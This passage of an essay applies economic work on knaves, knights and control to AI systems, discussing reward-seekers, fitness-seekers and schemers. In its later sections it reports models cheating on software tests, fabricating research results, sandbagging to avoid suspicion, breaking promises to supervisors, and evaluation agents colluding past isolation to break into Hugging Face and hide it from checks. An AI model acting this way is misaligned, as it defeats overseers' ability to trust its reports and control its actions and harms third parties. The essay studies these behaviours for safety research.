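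In this example, raising the government wage to $650 would attract honest people who previously couldn't justify the pay cut in the country where bribes are common, but people who care mainly about money in the country where bribes are rare. Barfort and his coauthors predict that higher public pay in Denmark would attract more dishonest candidates. The Indian study did not vary wages, so it does not test the prediction for the corrupt country. Both studies also rely mostly on students' stated job preferences, and some students may have ended up in other jobs.

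### Why do the results differ?

Applicants' existing knowledge of a job may explain much of the difference between Mexico and Uganda. Even the lower Mexican wage was more than about 65 per cent of people in the region earned, so applicants could not have mistaken either advertised job for voluntary work. Ugandan women knew community health work as a sideline that paid very little, so an offer of $59 a month would have looked like a different kind of job. A wage should affect applicants' beliefs less when the job has an established reputation, as nursing and teaching do.

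The employer's choice of recruits matters too. BRAC had only two or three applicants for each post, so it could do little to correct the mix that its leaflets attracted. Zambia's recruiters hired talented applicants, and the career advertisement had not reduced public spirit in that group. In the clinic example, testing applicants for ability also removes the drawback of a higher wage. But an employer can't count on selecting for ability if the ablest applicants have good alternatives and she offers more than any of them could earn elsewhere, because able people will then apply even if they don't care about the mission.

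It also matters whether ability and public spirit go together among potential applicants. The Mexican results suggest that they did, if the questionnaire answers are accurate. The relationship may vary between occupations in the same country. For example, medical schools that select for both grades and volunteering would tend to produce doctors with more of each, while in other fields the most able people may never have had a reason to think about public service.

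These explanations all came after the results, and Mexico, Uganda and Zambia differ in many other ways. A better test would use one job in one country, describe it fully to some candidates and vaguely to others, and vary the wage within each group. If higher pay deters volunteers mainly because of what it suggests about the job, it should do so only among candidates given the vague description.

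## Should institutions be designed for knaves or for knights?

Even a careful employer will probably hire some people who care about the mission and some who don't, and she has to decide how closely to check their work without being sure which are which. Political philosophers discussed this problem in governments long before economists studied it in firms. They called a person who acts only from self-interest a knave. Recent writers on public services call someone who acts from public spirit a knight. A pay-driven worker is one kind of knave, but a knave may also want power, status or an easy life.

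### Hume's maxim

The philosopher David Hume made the classic case for distrust in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), where he endorsed an existing maxim that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave". Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the phrase from him. *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* (Brennan, 2000) quotes it in discussing who should guard the guardians, a central question in public choice, which applies economics to politics.

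Hume did not think that everyone is a knave. He found it strange that the maxim could be true in politics and yet "false in fact", and offered two explanations. First, most people care about their honour, but a member of a party wins his own side's approval by serving its interests and soon learns to ignore his opponents. Second, assemblies decide by majority. If 51 of 100 members vote from self-interest, the assembly acts as if all 100 had, and Hume believed that self-interest would always sway the majority. His argument is about groups that share power, so a hospital manager can't use it to decide how to treat one nurse.

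Hume's remedy was to divide power so that each group serves the public by pursuing its own interest. The House of Commons controlled the government's money and could have used that control to take over the king's powers. He thought it held back because the Crown had many offices to give out, and most members stood to lose if the Commons took too much power. But he added that the Crown also needed help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house", so even his own example of a successful check depended on some knights.

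### Public services for both types

The economist Julian Le Grand applied the question to the welfare state in *Knights, Knaves or Pawns* (1997). He argued that policy-makers used to see the people who paid for and ran public services as knights, and the people who used them as passive pawns, but had come to see everyone as a knave. Le Grand wrote that neither view rested on evidence, and called for "robust" policies that would work whatever people's motives were.

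Le Grand developed the idea in a book. In a review of it, Leigh (2004) picks out the questions of whether to assume that government employees are altruistic or self-interested, and how much choice citizens should have over the services they receive. Another review, *Should Citizens of a Welfare State Be Transformed into “Queens”?* (2005), explains that Le Grand's knaves need not break any law.

In *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy*, Le Grand (2003) proposes a "discriminating" school voucher, worth more for poorer children. Suppose a poorer child costs $6,500 a year to teach well and other children cost $5,500. If the government pays schools $6,000 for every child, a knavish head avoids poorer children because he loses $500 on each. A knightly head admits them and runs short of money. If the government pays $7,000 for each poorer child, both heads can afford to admit them, and the knave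 has a reason to do so.

But a school receives the voucher for admitting a child, whether or not it teaches him well. A knavish head could take the $7,000 and spend only $4,000 on him. The scheme therefore suits both knaves and knights only if parents or inspectors can recognize bad teaching.

According to the World Bank's *Fear, greed or altruism*, Le Grand distinguishes trust, mistrust, voice and choice as four ways to organize services. Trust leaves knights to do their work, mistrust controls knaves, voice lets users complain, and choice lets them go elsewhere. When patients can choose, a clinic that loses them has a reason to improve whether its staff want the income or want to help. Choice works only if patients can tell good care from bad, which is often hard in medicine.

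### Do rules for knaves produce knaves?

Hume's maxim looks less sensible as a precaution if checks change knights as well as restrain knaves, and Frey (1997) argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* that they do. In his view, laws that express distrust can destroy citizens' goodwill towards the state, so a constitution has to be strict enough to deter exploitation but still convey trust. The economist Samuel Bowles repeats Frey's warning that a constitution for knaves may produce knaves, citing as evidence the daycare centres where parents came later after a fine for lateness was introduced.

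In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (2012), the philosopher Philip Pettit asks which kinds of regulation make sense if people are rational. As Coates summarizes the argument, rational people want social acceptance as well as money, and they often do the right thing without weighing costs and benefits.

Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*, gives the example of a reader in a public library who is briefly tempted to steal a book. She feels ashamed of the thought and never works out her chances of getting away with it. Heavy rewards or punishments could lead people to make such calculations. Pettit describes an employee who must watch the clock because he faces a severe penalty for lateness. He may resent the suspicion, and he learns when he could be late without anyone noticing. Honest people can also infer from a new penalty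 that others are cheating, which gives them less reason to comply.

Tena-Sánchez cites a 1982 study by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, which argued that regulation based mainly on sanctions can create an organized culture of resistance among businesses. Companies tell each other about loopholes, and the state responds with more detailed rules. Inspectors may then concentrate on easy-to-see violations and neglect more serious problems.

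These mechanisms are plausible, but most studies of temporary payments found no lasting loss of motivation. *In defense of knavish constitutions* makes the opposing case that politics itself creates knaves, whatever the constitution, and that constraints cultivate virtue better than their absence does. For example, a politician who can't take bribes without getting caught may never get into the habit of taking them.

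### The hidden costs of control

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested how people react when someone chooses to control them. In their game, an agent has 120 points and can give some to a principal, who receives two points for every one the agent gives up. Before the agent decides, the principal can require a minimum amount or leave the choice free. A knave gives only what he has to, so a principal who expects a knave should always impose the minimum.

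The researchers tested minimums of 5, 10 and 20 points, with about 70 pairs of people for each. Every agent stated what he would give in each of the two cases.

| Minimum the principal could require | Average gift if she left the agent free | Average gift if she imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Imposing the minimum of 5 cut the average gift by half, because it forced very little out of the knaves and offended many of the others. The minimum of 20 was worthwhile because it forced much more out of the knaves. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the control as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

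Later experiments found a weaker effect. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 people in all, and published the results in 2012. They still found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to make control clearly counterproductive. That year, Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found that a minimum often did no harm when both sides had agreed to it.

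The reaction to control may also depend on the relationship. In *Team Building and Hidden Costs of Control* (Riener and Wiederhold, 2016), some people played a cooperative game before the control game, while others worked alone. Those who had played the cooperative game made more effort throughout, but control reduced their effort more. If this holds at work, a manager who has built up goodwill has more to lose by introducing checks.

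All these experiments measured one-off reactions among people who had little at stake. An employee who has worked under the same checks for years may no longer infer anything from them.

### Can moderate enforcement be the worst kind?

Bohnet, Frey and Huck argued in *More Order with Less Law* (2000) that enforcement can damage honesty most when it is moderate. Their game resembles hiring a builder. If the customer refuses the deal, each player gets 50 cents. If she accepts and the builder keeps his word, each gets $1.50. If he breaks it, chance determines whether the law catches him. If he is caught, she gets $1.50 and he gets $1.20. If he isn't, she gets 20 cents and he gets $2.50.

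| Chance that the law catches a cheat | Customer's average with a cheat | Builder's average from cheating | Deals kept in the first three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.33 | $2.37 | 21 of 41 |
| 50% | $0.85 | $1.85 | 25 of 78 |
| 90% | $1.37 | $1.33 | 36 of 42 |

At 90 per cent enforcement, cheating doesn't pay, so even a knave keeps his word. At 10 per cent, a customer does worse by dealing with a cheat than by refusing, so she looks for an honest builder, and honest builders get more work. At 50 per cent, she makes 85 cents on average even with a cheat, so she accepts a deal with anyone. Cheats then average $1.85, while honest builders earn $1.50. The model assumes that whichever type earns more becomes more common, so it predicts that honest builders will gradually disappear under moderate enforcement.

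The researchers tested this on 154 students. The last column of the table covers the sessions in which players changed partners every round. Builders kept their word least often under moderate enforcement, in 32 per cent of accepted deals. But customers accepted nearly every deal under moderate enforcement and only about half under weak enforcement. Builders kept their word in 30 per cent of all possible deals under moderate enforcement and 26 per cent under weak, so customers as a group were no worse served.

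In the last six rounds, everyone played under weak enforcement. The share of accepted deals that builders kept rose from 41 to 77 per cent. Of the 69 builders, 33 switched from cheating to keeping their word and never switched back, although cheating still paid more. Bohnet and colleagues also found that the longer a group had played under weak enforcement, the more likely its builders were to keep their word.

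The effect of past enforcement is less certain, because the two universities gave opposite results. At Berkeley, builders who started under moderate enforcement kept 11 of 34 deals in the last six rounds, while those who started under weak enforcement kept 31 of 38. At the other university, the moderate-enforcement group kept 28 of 32 and the weak-enforcement group kept 36 of 55.

The experiment also left out an essential part of the model. Customers couldn't favour honest builders because they didn't know whom they were dealing with. Perhaps builders became more honest because they saw customers refusing deals and realized that cheating was ruining the market for all of them.

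### How many knights justify trust?

Suppose that an unchecked knight produces 10 units of value for her employer, but only 8 if he checks her work, because checks take time and she resents them. A knave produces nothing unchecked and 6 with checks. If a share p of the staff are knights, average output is

without checks: 10p

with checks: 8p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 2p

Average output is the same with and without checks when p is 0.75, so checks raise output only if fewer than 75 per cent of the staff are knights. They raise it from 6 to 7.2 if 60 per cent are knights, but lower it from 9 to 7.8 if 90 per cent are.

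More generally, let G be what a check gains from each knave and L what it loses from each knight. Checking pays if

p < G / (G + L)

Here G is 6 and L is 2. The experiments on control are mainly evidence about L. If the replications are right that hidden costs are small, and L, the loss from checking a knight, is 0.5 instead of 2, checking is worthwhile unless more than about 92 per cent of the staff are knights.

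Frey warns that checks might reduce p itself. In the extreme case, they eventually turn every knight into a knave, and everyone produces 6. Even then, checking is worthwhile if fewer than 60 per cent of the staff were knights to begin with. But the employer can no longer remove the checks, because output would fall to zero. He would also see only knaves and might conclude that he had been right to distrust his staff.

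### When one knave can do great harm

So far, we have assumed that the worst a knave can do is produce nothing. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) describe an argument for strict constitutions in which knaves can do worse. According to this argument, if harm grows disproportionately as behaviour gets worse, it is a mistake to design rules for the average person, because the law must guard against the worst case.

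Suppose an organization has 99 knights and one knave. If the knave does nothing, the staff produce 990 units without checks and 798 with them, so the employer should trust everyone. If the knave can destroy 1,000 units when nobody checks him, total output without checks is −10. Checks that reliably stop him raise it to 798. In that case, checking yields more output unless more than about 99.8 per cent of the staff are knights.

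This is the best case for Hume's rule, and it fits his subject because a ruler who controls the army or the treasury can do enormous damage. It also suggests putting checks on dangerous powers more than on people's general conduct. A charity should probably require two signatures on every large payment its treasurer makes, but it has no similar reason to monitor when she arrives at work.

The argument depends on how reliable the checks are. Suppose they create so much resentment that the number of knaves rises from 1 to 20, and that each knave will cause a disaster unless the checks stop him. Without checks, the employer can expect one disaster. With checks that fail 1 per cent of the time, he can expect 0.2, and with checks that fail 10 per cent of the time, he can expect two. In this example, he is better off without checks if they fail more than 5 per cent of the time. An employer who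 relies on Hume's rule therefore needs checks that work against a determined knave, and should still avoid insulting everyone else.

### Designs that avoid the choice

An employer doesn't have to treat everyone as a knave or everyone as a knight. As Tena-Sánchez explains, Pettit recommends screening people and options before turning to sanctions. In some legal systems, for example, each side in a trial can reject a juror who has an interest in the outcome. Rejecting a juror doesn't imply that they would have been dishonest, and it reduces the need to watch or threaten the others. Pettit then recommends mild sanctions that don't presume bad motives, with harsher ones available for people who keep behaving like knaves.

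Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a "pyramid" of sanctions for regulating businesses along these lines. A regulator starts with persuasion and gets tougher only when gentler methods fail, ending with a drastic step such as revoking the company's licence. If 80 of 100 companies comply after a conversation and 15 more after a fine, only five face losing their licence. Most companies find the regulator reasonable, but all of them know it can impose severe sanctions.

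The pyramid works best when violations are small and repeated. It offers little protection against a knave who can do the damage in a single violation, because the regulator is still trying persuasion at that point. For such cases, the regulator needs a strict check from the start.

A strict check may cause less offence if it applies to everyone. If a manager inspects only one cashier's till, he will probably think she suspects him. If she counts every till each night, including her own, he has no reason to take it personally. Laboratory evidence supports this. In Kosfeld and Falk's study, agents gave more when the experimenters set the minimum than when the principal chose to impose it. Kessler and Leider later found that the hidden cost of control, the amount agents hold back because a minimum is imposed on them, disappeared when the minimum bound both parties.

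Explaining that a check is routine should help for the same reason, if it's true. But routine checks still take time and can limit people's freedom. A nurse who has to record every decision has less time for patients, even if she doesn't feel insulted.

An employer can also sort people into roles, trusting some to work unchecked and checking the rest. Suppose she has 75 knights and 25 knaves, with the same outputs as in the original example. A knight produces 10 units unchecked and 8 checked, while a knave produces 0 unchecked and 6 checked. Treating everyone the same gives 750 units, with or without checks. If she could identify the knights perfectly and check only the knaves, she would get 900. If her test correctly classifies 80 per cent of each type, she trusts 60 knights and 5 knaves, checks the others, and gets 840.

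Sorting is much less attractive when knaves are dangerous. If each unchecked knave destroys 100 units, the five who pass the test reduce the total from 840 to 340, so the employer would do better to check everyone. The test may also become less accurate once knaves realize what they can gain by posing as knights.

The metric-internalizing worker, who mistakes the measure for the goal, is neither a knave nor a knight in the useful sense. She is sincere, so she would probably pass a test of good character. If her employer then let her work unchecked, she might keep pursuing the wrong goal unnoticed. If he checked her work using the same measure, the results would look excellent. He would have to look at what her work achieves to find the problem.

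## Which AI systems resemble the pay-driven worker?

AI developers who judge a system only by the scores they trained it on risk the same error as an employer who uses a metric to check a worker who has come to value that metric for its own sake. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares AI systems that satisfy the letter of their training with teachers who teach to the test and scientists who publish weak papers to advance their careers. Such a system could resemble any of several kinds of worker, depending on its goal.

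### Pay, measure and goal in AI training

Suppose developers want a system that writes working software. They give it programming tasks, and a program called a grader runs tests on the system's code. The system gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

| | Call centre | Coding system |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The bonus | The reward of 1 or 0 |
| Performance measure | Average call time | Whether the tests pass |
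| Principal's goal | Solved problems | Software that works |

A reward-seeker, like the pay-driven worker, makes the tests pass only because that earns the reward. A proxy-goal agent may value passing tests for its own sake, like the metric-internalizing worker. It may instead value something close to working software, like the mission-driven worker, in which case it would fix a fault that no test covers.

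Pay and measure are harder to distinguish for the coding system than for the call-centre worker. The worker's bonus goes into her bank account and her call times go into a log, so she can easily want one without the other. The coding system's reward comes straight from the test results, so wanting the reward and wanting the tests to pass lead to different actions only in unusual situations, such as when it could change the recorded reward while the tests still failed. Alex Mallen's Redwood Research essay *Fitness-Seekers* uses "reward-seeker" broadly enough to include systems that want to do well by the training criteria, whether or not they care about the reward number itself.

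Mallen also describes a system that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but believes that users want whatever earns reward. This is very close to surrogation, since the system has a mistaken belief about the goal, not a new desire. It would mostly behave like a reward-seeker, but might improve if someone convinced it that users wanted something else.

### People, companies and AI systems

AI forecasters have also compared training with what happens to a company founded on a lofty mission or a person who professes altruistic goals. The market rewards the company for profits and good publicity, and friends and colleagues reward the person with approval. After several years, either may have changed a lot. In this comparison, the reward-seeking AI corresponds to a company obsessed with its share price or an employee obsessed with the next promotion.

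An agent's original aims may survive only as a limit on what it will do. Suppose a company can make $10 million by openly betraying its mission, $8 million by quietly neglecting it, or $5 million by serving it well. The company rejects the first option because it plainly conflicts with the mission statement, then takes the $8 million. An AI system could similarly refuse anything its developers have clearly forbidden and still cheat wherever the rules are vague. Observers might call it mission-driven or pay-driven, depending on which choices they saw.

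Reward could also be compared to a person's experience instead of their pay, since it changes an AI system whether or not the system wants it. A child whose parents praised her for good manners may grow into an adult who is polite without hoping for praise. Similarly, a system could get all its habits from reward and still not seek it.

### Fitness-seekers

Mallen argues that reward-seekers belong to a larger family he calls fitness-seekers, systems whose goal is to do well in whatever process determines which behaviour survives training and gets used. He describes three main kinds.

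A system that seeks reward on the episode tries to get the highest reward for its current task. An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, usually one attempt at a task. Such a system is like a salesperson who thinks only about this quarter's bonus.

A system that seeks return on the action cares about an even smaller unit. In basic reinforcement learning, the training algorithm strengthens each action according to its return, which is the reward that follows it, with later rewards counting for less:

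return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose careful groundwork loses a system 1 point now and gains it 3 points at the next step. A system that maximizes total reward would do the groundwork, since it adds 2 points overall. But if γ is 0.2, which is unusually low, the groundwork changes the current action's return by −1 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, so a system that maximizes only that return would skip it.

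Developers usually train language models with a single reward at the end of a task. Every action then has the same return, apart from any discounting, so the two kinds of system behave alike.

The third kind of system acts so that developers will choose to deploy it, even if that means giving up reward. It is like an employee who turns down a suspiciously large commission to keep her job. A manager who predicted her behaviour from the commission rate would get it wrong, although she is no more devoted to the company's mission than the salesperson is.

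### Why might training produce them?

Mallen's argument starts from three kinds of motive that would score about as well as possible in training: fitness-seeking, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower drives that together happen to produce high scores. A scheming system has some long-term goal and scores well so that it will later get the chance to pursue that goal.

A fitness-seeker has one goal that applies to every task, so training may strengthen that goal more often than any single piece of a patchwork. A schemer also has a single goal, but it has to keep working out whether scoring well still serves that goal. This extra reasoning might fade because training never requires it, just as someone who takes an office job to pay for writing a novel may, after ten years, care only about the next promotion.

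This argument is about which motives would do well if they arose, but Mallen says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. He also points out that developers can help well-meaning systems compete. In one technique, inoculation prompting, developers tell the system during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. A system that wants to follow instructions can then earn high reward without learning to disobey them.

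Language models are trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. This weakens the older objection that a system can't learn to seek reward if it never thinks about it, because reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it.

### Mixed motives

Real systems may have several motives at once. In a later Redwood Research essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen argues that much of the danger comes from systems that are partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a similar system, which mostly wants to help but does sloppy safety research because it is also driven to score well.

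The balance between motives could depend on whether a system thinks it is in training. Suppose a system assigns a value of 10 to the reward it could get by cheating and 4 to its own honesty, and believes it is in training with probability p. If it multiplies the value of the reward by p, it cheats when 10p is greater than 4, which means when p is above 0.4. It would look pay-driven in tests that resemble training and mission-driven in ordinary use.

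Another system might always act as if it were in training, however strong the evidence that it is not, and so would cheat at any value of p. Mallen sees some reason for training to favour this system, because it never misses a reward by mistaking training for real use, but he thinks this selection pressure may be weak.

A model's motives may also vary with the kind of work it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that tries to satisfy users in ordinary chat but thinks about graders during long tasks like those in its training. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations.

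### Cheating on software tasks

In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up (METR, 2026). It counted a model as cheating if the model improved its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task ruled out. Sol sometimes uncovered hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

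The cheating made it hard to estimate how capable the model was. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The result was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider either figure robust.

A reward-seeker would cheat in this way, and so would a system that values passing tests for its own sake. A system that wanted to help might also cheat if it misunderstood which methods were allowed. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how much a model cheats. Cheating could also be a habit. In a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may learn to skip difficult tests without ever reasoning about reward.

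METR was mainly testing the model's capabilities, so its results can't separate these explanations. An experimenter could try to do so by giving copies of the model the same tasks and loopholes under different conditions:

- Some copies learn that an expert will score the code and ignore the test results. A reward-seeker should lose interest in the loophole, while a system that values passing tests should keep using it.
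- Some learn that code which exploits the loophole is useless to the user, although it will still earn full marks. A system that had misunderstood the task should stop using it, while a reward-seeker should carry on.
- Some face a loophole unlike any in training. A system acting from a narrow habit should miss it.

METR also found that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR is somewhat reassured by how overt the problems were, because this suggests OpenAI would notice worse ones. It might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in cheating would be good news if the model had become more mission-driven, but a model that wanted above all to be deployed would show the same fall.

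OpenAI's review of the report is a reason for some caution. The company had the right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review.

### What developers report

OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to the trade magazine R&D World. We might expect a pay-driven researcher to fabricate results too if the employer counted them but rarely checked them.

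Besides wanting to score well, a system may have other reasons for doing poor work on tasks that are hard to check. Mallen notes that it may be bad at such work because it had little useful feedback on it in training, or it may not be trying very hard. To test whether the system lacks the skill, developers could tell it that experts will examine its research closely. If the quality jumped at once, the system probably already had the skill and had not been using it, whereas a system that lacked the skill would need more training to improve.

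Anthropic has reported that some of its models think about their graders. Højmark and colleagues describe versions of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training that speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. In another case, a Claude Mythos model accessed the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

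A reward-seeker might hide its cheating to avoid a penalty, a deployment-seeker to avoid being withdrawn, and a schemer to protect its long-term plans. To tell these apart, developers could vary what the model expects to happen if it gets caught. A system that cares only about its current reward should stop hiding its cheating if discovery would come too late to affect that reward. The others should still hide it if discovery could keep them from being deployed.

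A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of its motives. When a model writes that an answer will earn more reward, it may just mean that the answer is better, be repeating the way people write about AI, or want the reward only as a means to something else. Models also don't always mention the grader when they act on its preferences. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

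### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 transcripts to find out what the agents did and why. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

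OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted method. They looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution, and tried to find out from Hugging Face how the scorer worked.

The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

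| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for much of their analysis.

The interest in the scorer looks like reward-seeking, though it also fits an agent that only wanted its task to count as passed, since that agent would have needed the same information. These runs were evaluations, so passing would not necessarily have earned any training reward, but a reward-seeker that always acts as if it were in training would have tried to pass anyway.

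Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. This seems odd for agents that care only about their own reward, although some believed they had already ruined their chance of passing and so had little to lose. They may have learned to cooperate, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes involved working together. Or they may have treated the reward as shared, in which case helping the others was a way to seek it.

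A safe simulation could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give agents a good chance of passing, ask them to sacrifice it for the group, and tell some that they are scored individually and others that their scores are pooled. Reward-seekers should agree only if scores are pooled, while agents with a general wish to help their peers should sometimes agree either way.

The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues found that when the agents tried to disguise an attack, they were usually hiding it from the scorer or other automatic checks, and only rarely from people. This counts somewhat against the idea that they wanted above all to be deployed, because a system with that aim should try to hide the attack from its developers. But the agents may have misjudged who would read the transcripts.

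### Changing what a system believes about its grader

An employer can learn what motivates a worker by changing what she pays for. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, similarly changed what a model believed its grader rewarded. They couldn't rely on telling the model in a prompt, because when they described a conflict between grader and user that way, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

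They instead trained models on invented articles and textbooks about the preferences of graders, users and developers. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred one style of code and the developers another. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured

grader gap = share using the style in the copy whose grader prefers it − share using it in the other copy

If the shares were 80 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed the developers would have a negative gap, and one that always used its default style would have a gap of zero.

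To check the method, the researchers trained models to please the user, the grader or the developers. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of the three each model had learned to please. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, changed much less.

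They then applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little.

In another experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't complete its task without the tool. The table shows the behavior expected of models with different motives, followed by how often two versions of o3 broke the promise.

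| | Grader rewards completing the task, developers want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, developers want the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| Values completing tasks as such | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Follows the developers | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| Values honesty as such | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Early version of o3 | Broke it 40% of the time | 24% |
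| Late version of o3 | Broke it 87% of the time | 9% |

The late version behaved much like a pay-driven worker. If it had mainly valued completing tasks, it would have broken the promise often in both cases. The early version is harder to classify. Both sets of documents made it break fewer promises, perhaps because reading so much about honesty affected it whatever the grader rewarded.

These results are the clearest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking. But they come from unfinished versions of a model released in 2025, so we can't infer from them how common reward-seeking is in the models people use now.

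The experiment also can't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. Mallen suggests distinguishing these with an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own training in a sealed environment. The system understands that misbehaving may stop them from deploying it. A system that only seeks reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, while a schemer or a system that seeks deployment should decline.

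A mission-driven system would probably decline the offer too, so the developers learn much only if the system accepts. If they then train it not to accept, it may learn that such offers are never genuine and decline the next one even if reward is all it wants.

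## What do the economic findings suggest about such AI systems?

Developers rarely know for certain which motive a system has, but research on workers suggests what to expect from each motive. One of the better-supported findings is that people paid for the measured part of a job tend to neglect the rest. A reward-seeker should do the same, because work that nobody checks can't affect its reward.

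### Effort that earns no reward

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this idea into a model, which they present as a case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's. An AI agent has a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, to divide among the different qualities of its work. The developers value each quality at some amount w. Their evaluation rewards some qualities at a rate r and ignores the others. The agent acts as if it gave each quality one of these weights:

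checked: L·r + (1 − L)·w

unchecked: (1 − L)·w

L is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the developers' aims, which the agent has partly adopted. A system with L close to 1 resembles the pay-driven worker, and one with L close to 0 resembles the mission-driven worker.

Suppose a system has 100 units of effort to spend on analysing some data. The developers value code that passes its tests at 1 and sound conclusions at 2, but the grader only runs the tests and rewards passing them at 1. Suppose also that the quality of each part is the square root of the effort spent on it, so each further unit of effort helps less than the last. The agent does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights it puts on the two parts. Its weight on passing tests is 1 whatever L is, and its weight on sound conclusions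 is 2(1 − L).

| L | Effort on passing tests | Effort on sound conclusions | Quality on the tests | Value to the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| 0.8 | 86 | 14 | 9.3 | 16.7 |

When L is 0.8, the system does about twice as well on the tests as it would if L were 0, but its work is worth a quarter less. Developers who looked only at the test results would choose the worse system.

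Wang and Huang prove that if L is above zero and at least one quality goes unchecked, the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into the unchecked qualities, and its work is worth less than it could be. But their paper is a theoretical preprint with no experiments, and its conclusions depend on its assumptions. The proof doesn't establish how large L is in any real system. If L were 0.05 in this example, the developers would lose almost nothing.

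The economic findings suggest estimating L by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation. This would work for a reward-seeker that notices whether it is being evaluated. But a proxy-goal agent that values passing tests for its own sake would behave the same either way, so its estimated L would be near zero and it would look mission-driven.

A checked quality can get too much effort even when the grader values it less than the developers do, so their claim that it always gets too little is wrong as stated. In the example with L at 0.8, if the grader's reward for passing tests is lowered from 1 to 0.9, the agent still spends 84 units of effort on the tests, when the ideal is 20. This is because the agent divides its effort according to how the weights compare with each other, and the weight on sound conclusions is much further below its true value than the weight on tests.

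Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain more tools, because developers have to check how well the agent combines tools as well as how it uses each one. Ten tools make 45 pairs, so there could be 55 things to check. Forty tools make 780 pairs, which brings the total to 820. If developers can run five checks for each tool, they cover 91 per cent of the total with ten tools but only 24 per cent with forty.

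A developer could try to avoid this by giving the finished work one overall score. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent feedback on only one dimension. But a single score can depend on many qualities, like the combined measure of two tasks discussed earlier. A score that rose exactly in line with everything the developers valued would cause no distortion. Such a score is difficult to produce, and whether developers can produce it depends on their graders, not on the number of tools. Wang and Huang acknowledge that neglect will be milder where effort on a checked quality also improves an unchecked one.

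### Safety research that only looks good

Better checks can help a lot. If the grader in the example also rewarded sound conclusions at 1, half their worth, the value of the work at an L of 0.8 would rise from 16.7 to 21.8. But this assumes that the grader can recognize a sound conclusion. If it can only tell whether a conclusion looks sound, it gives the system a reason to make its work look better.

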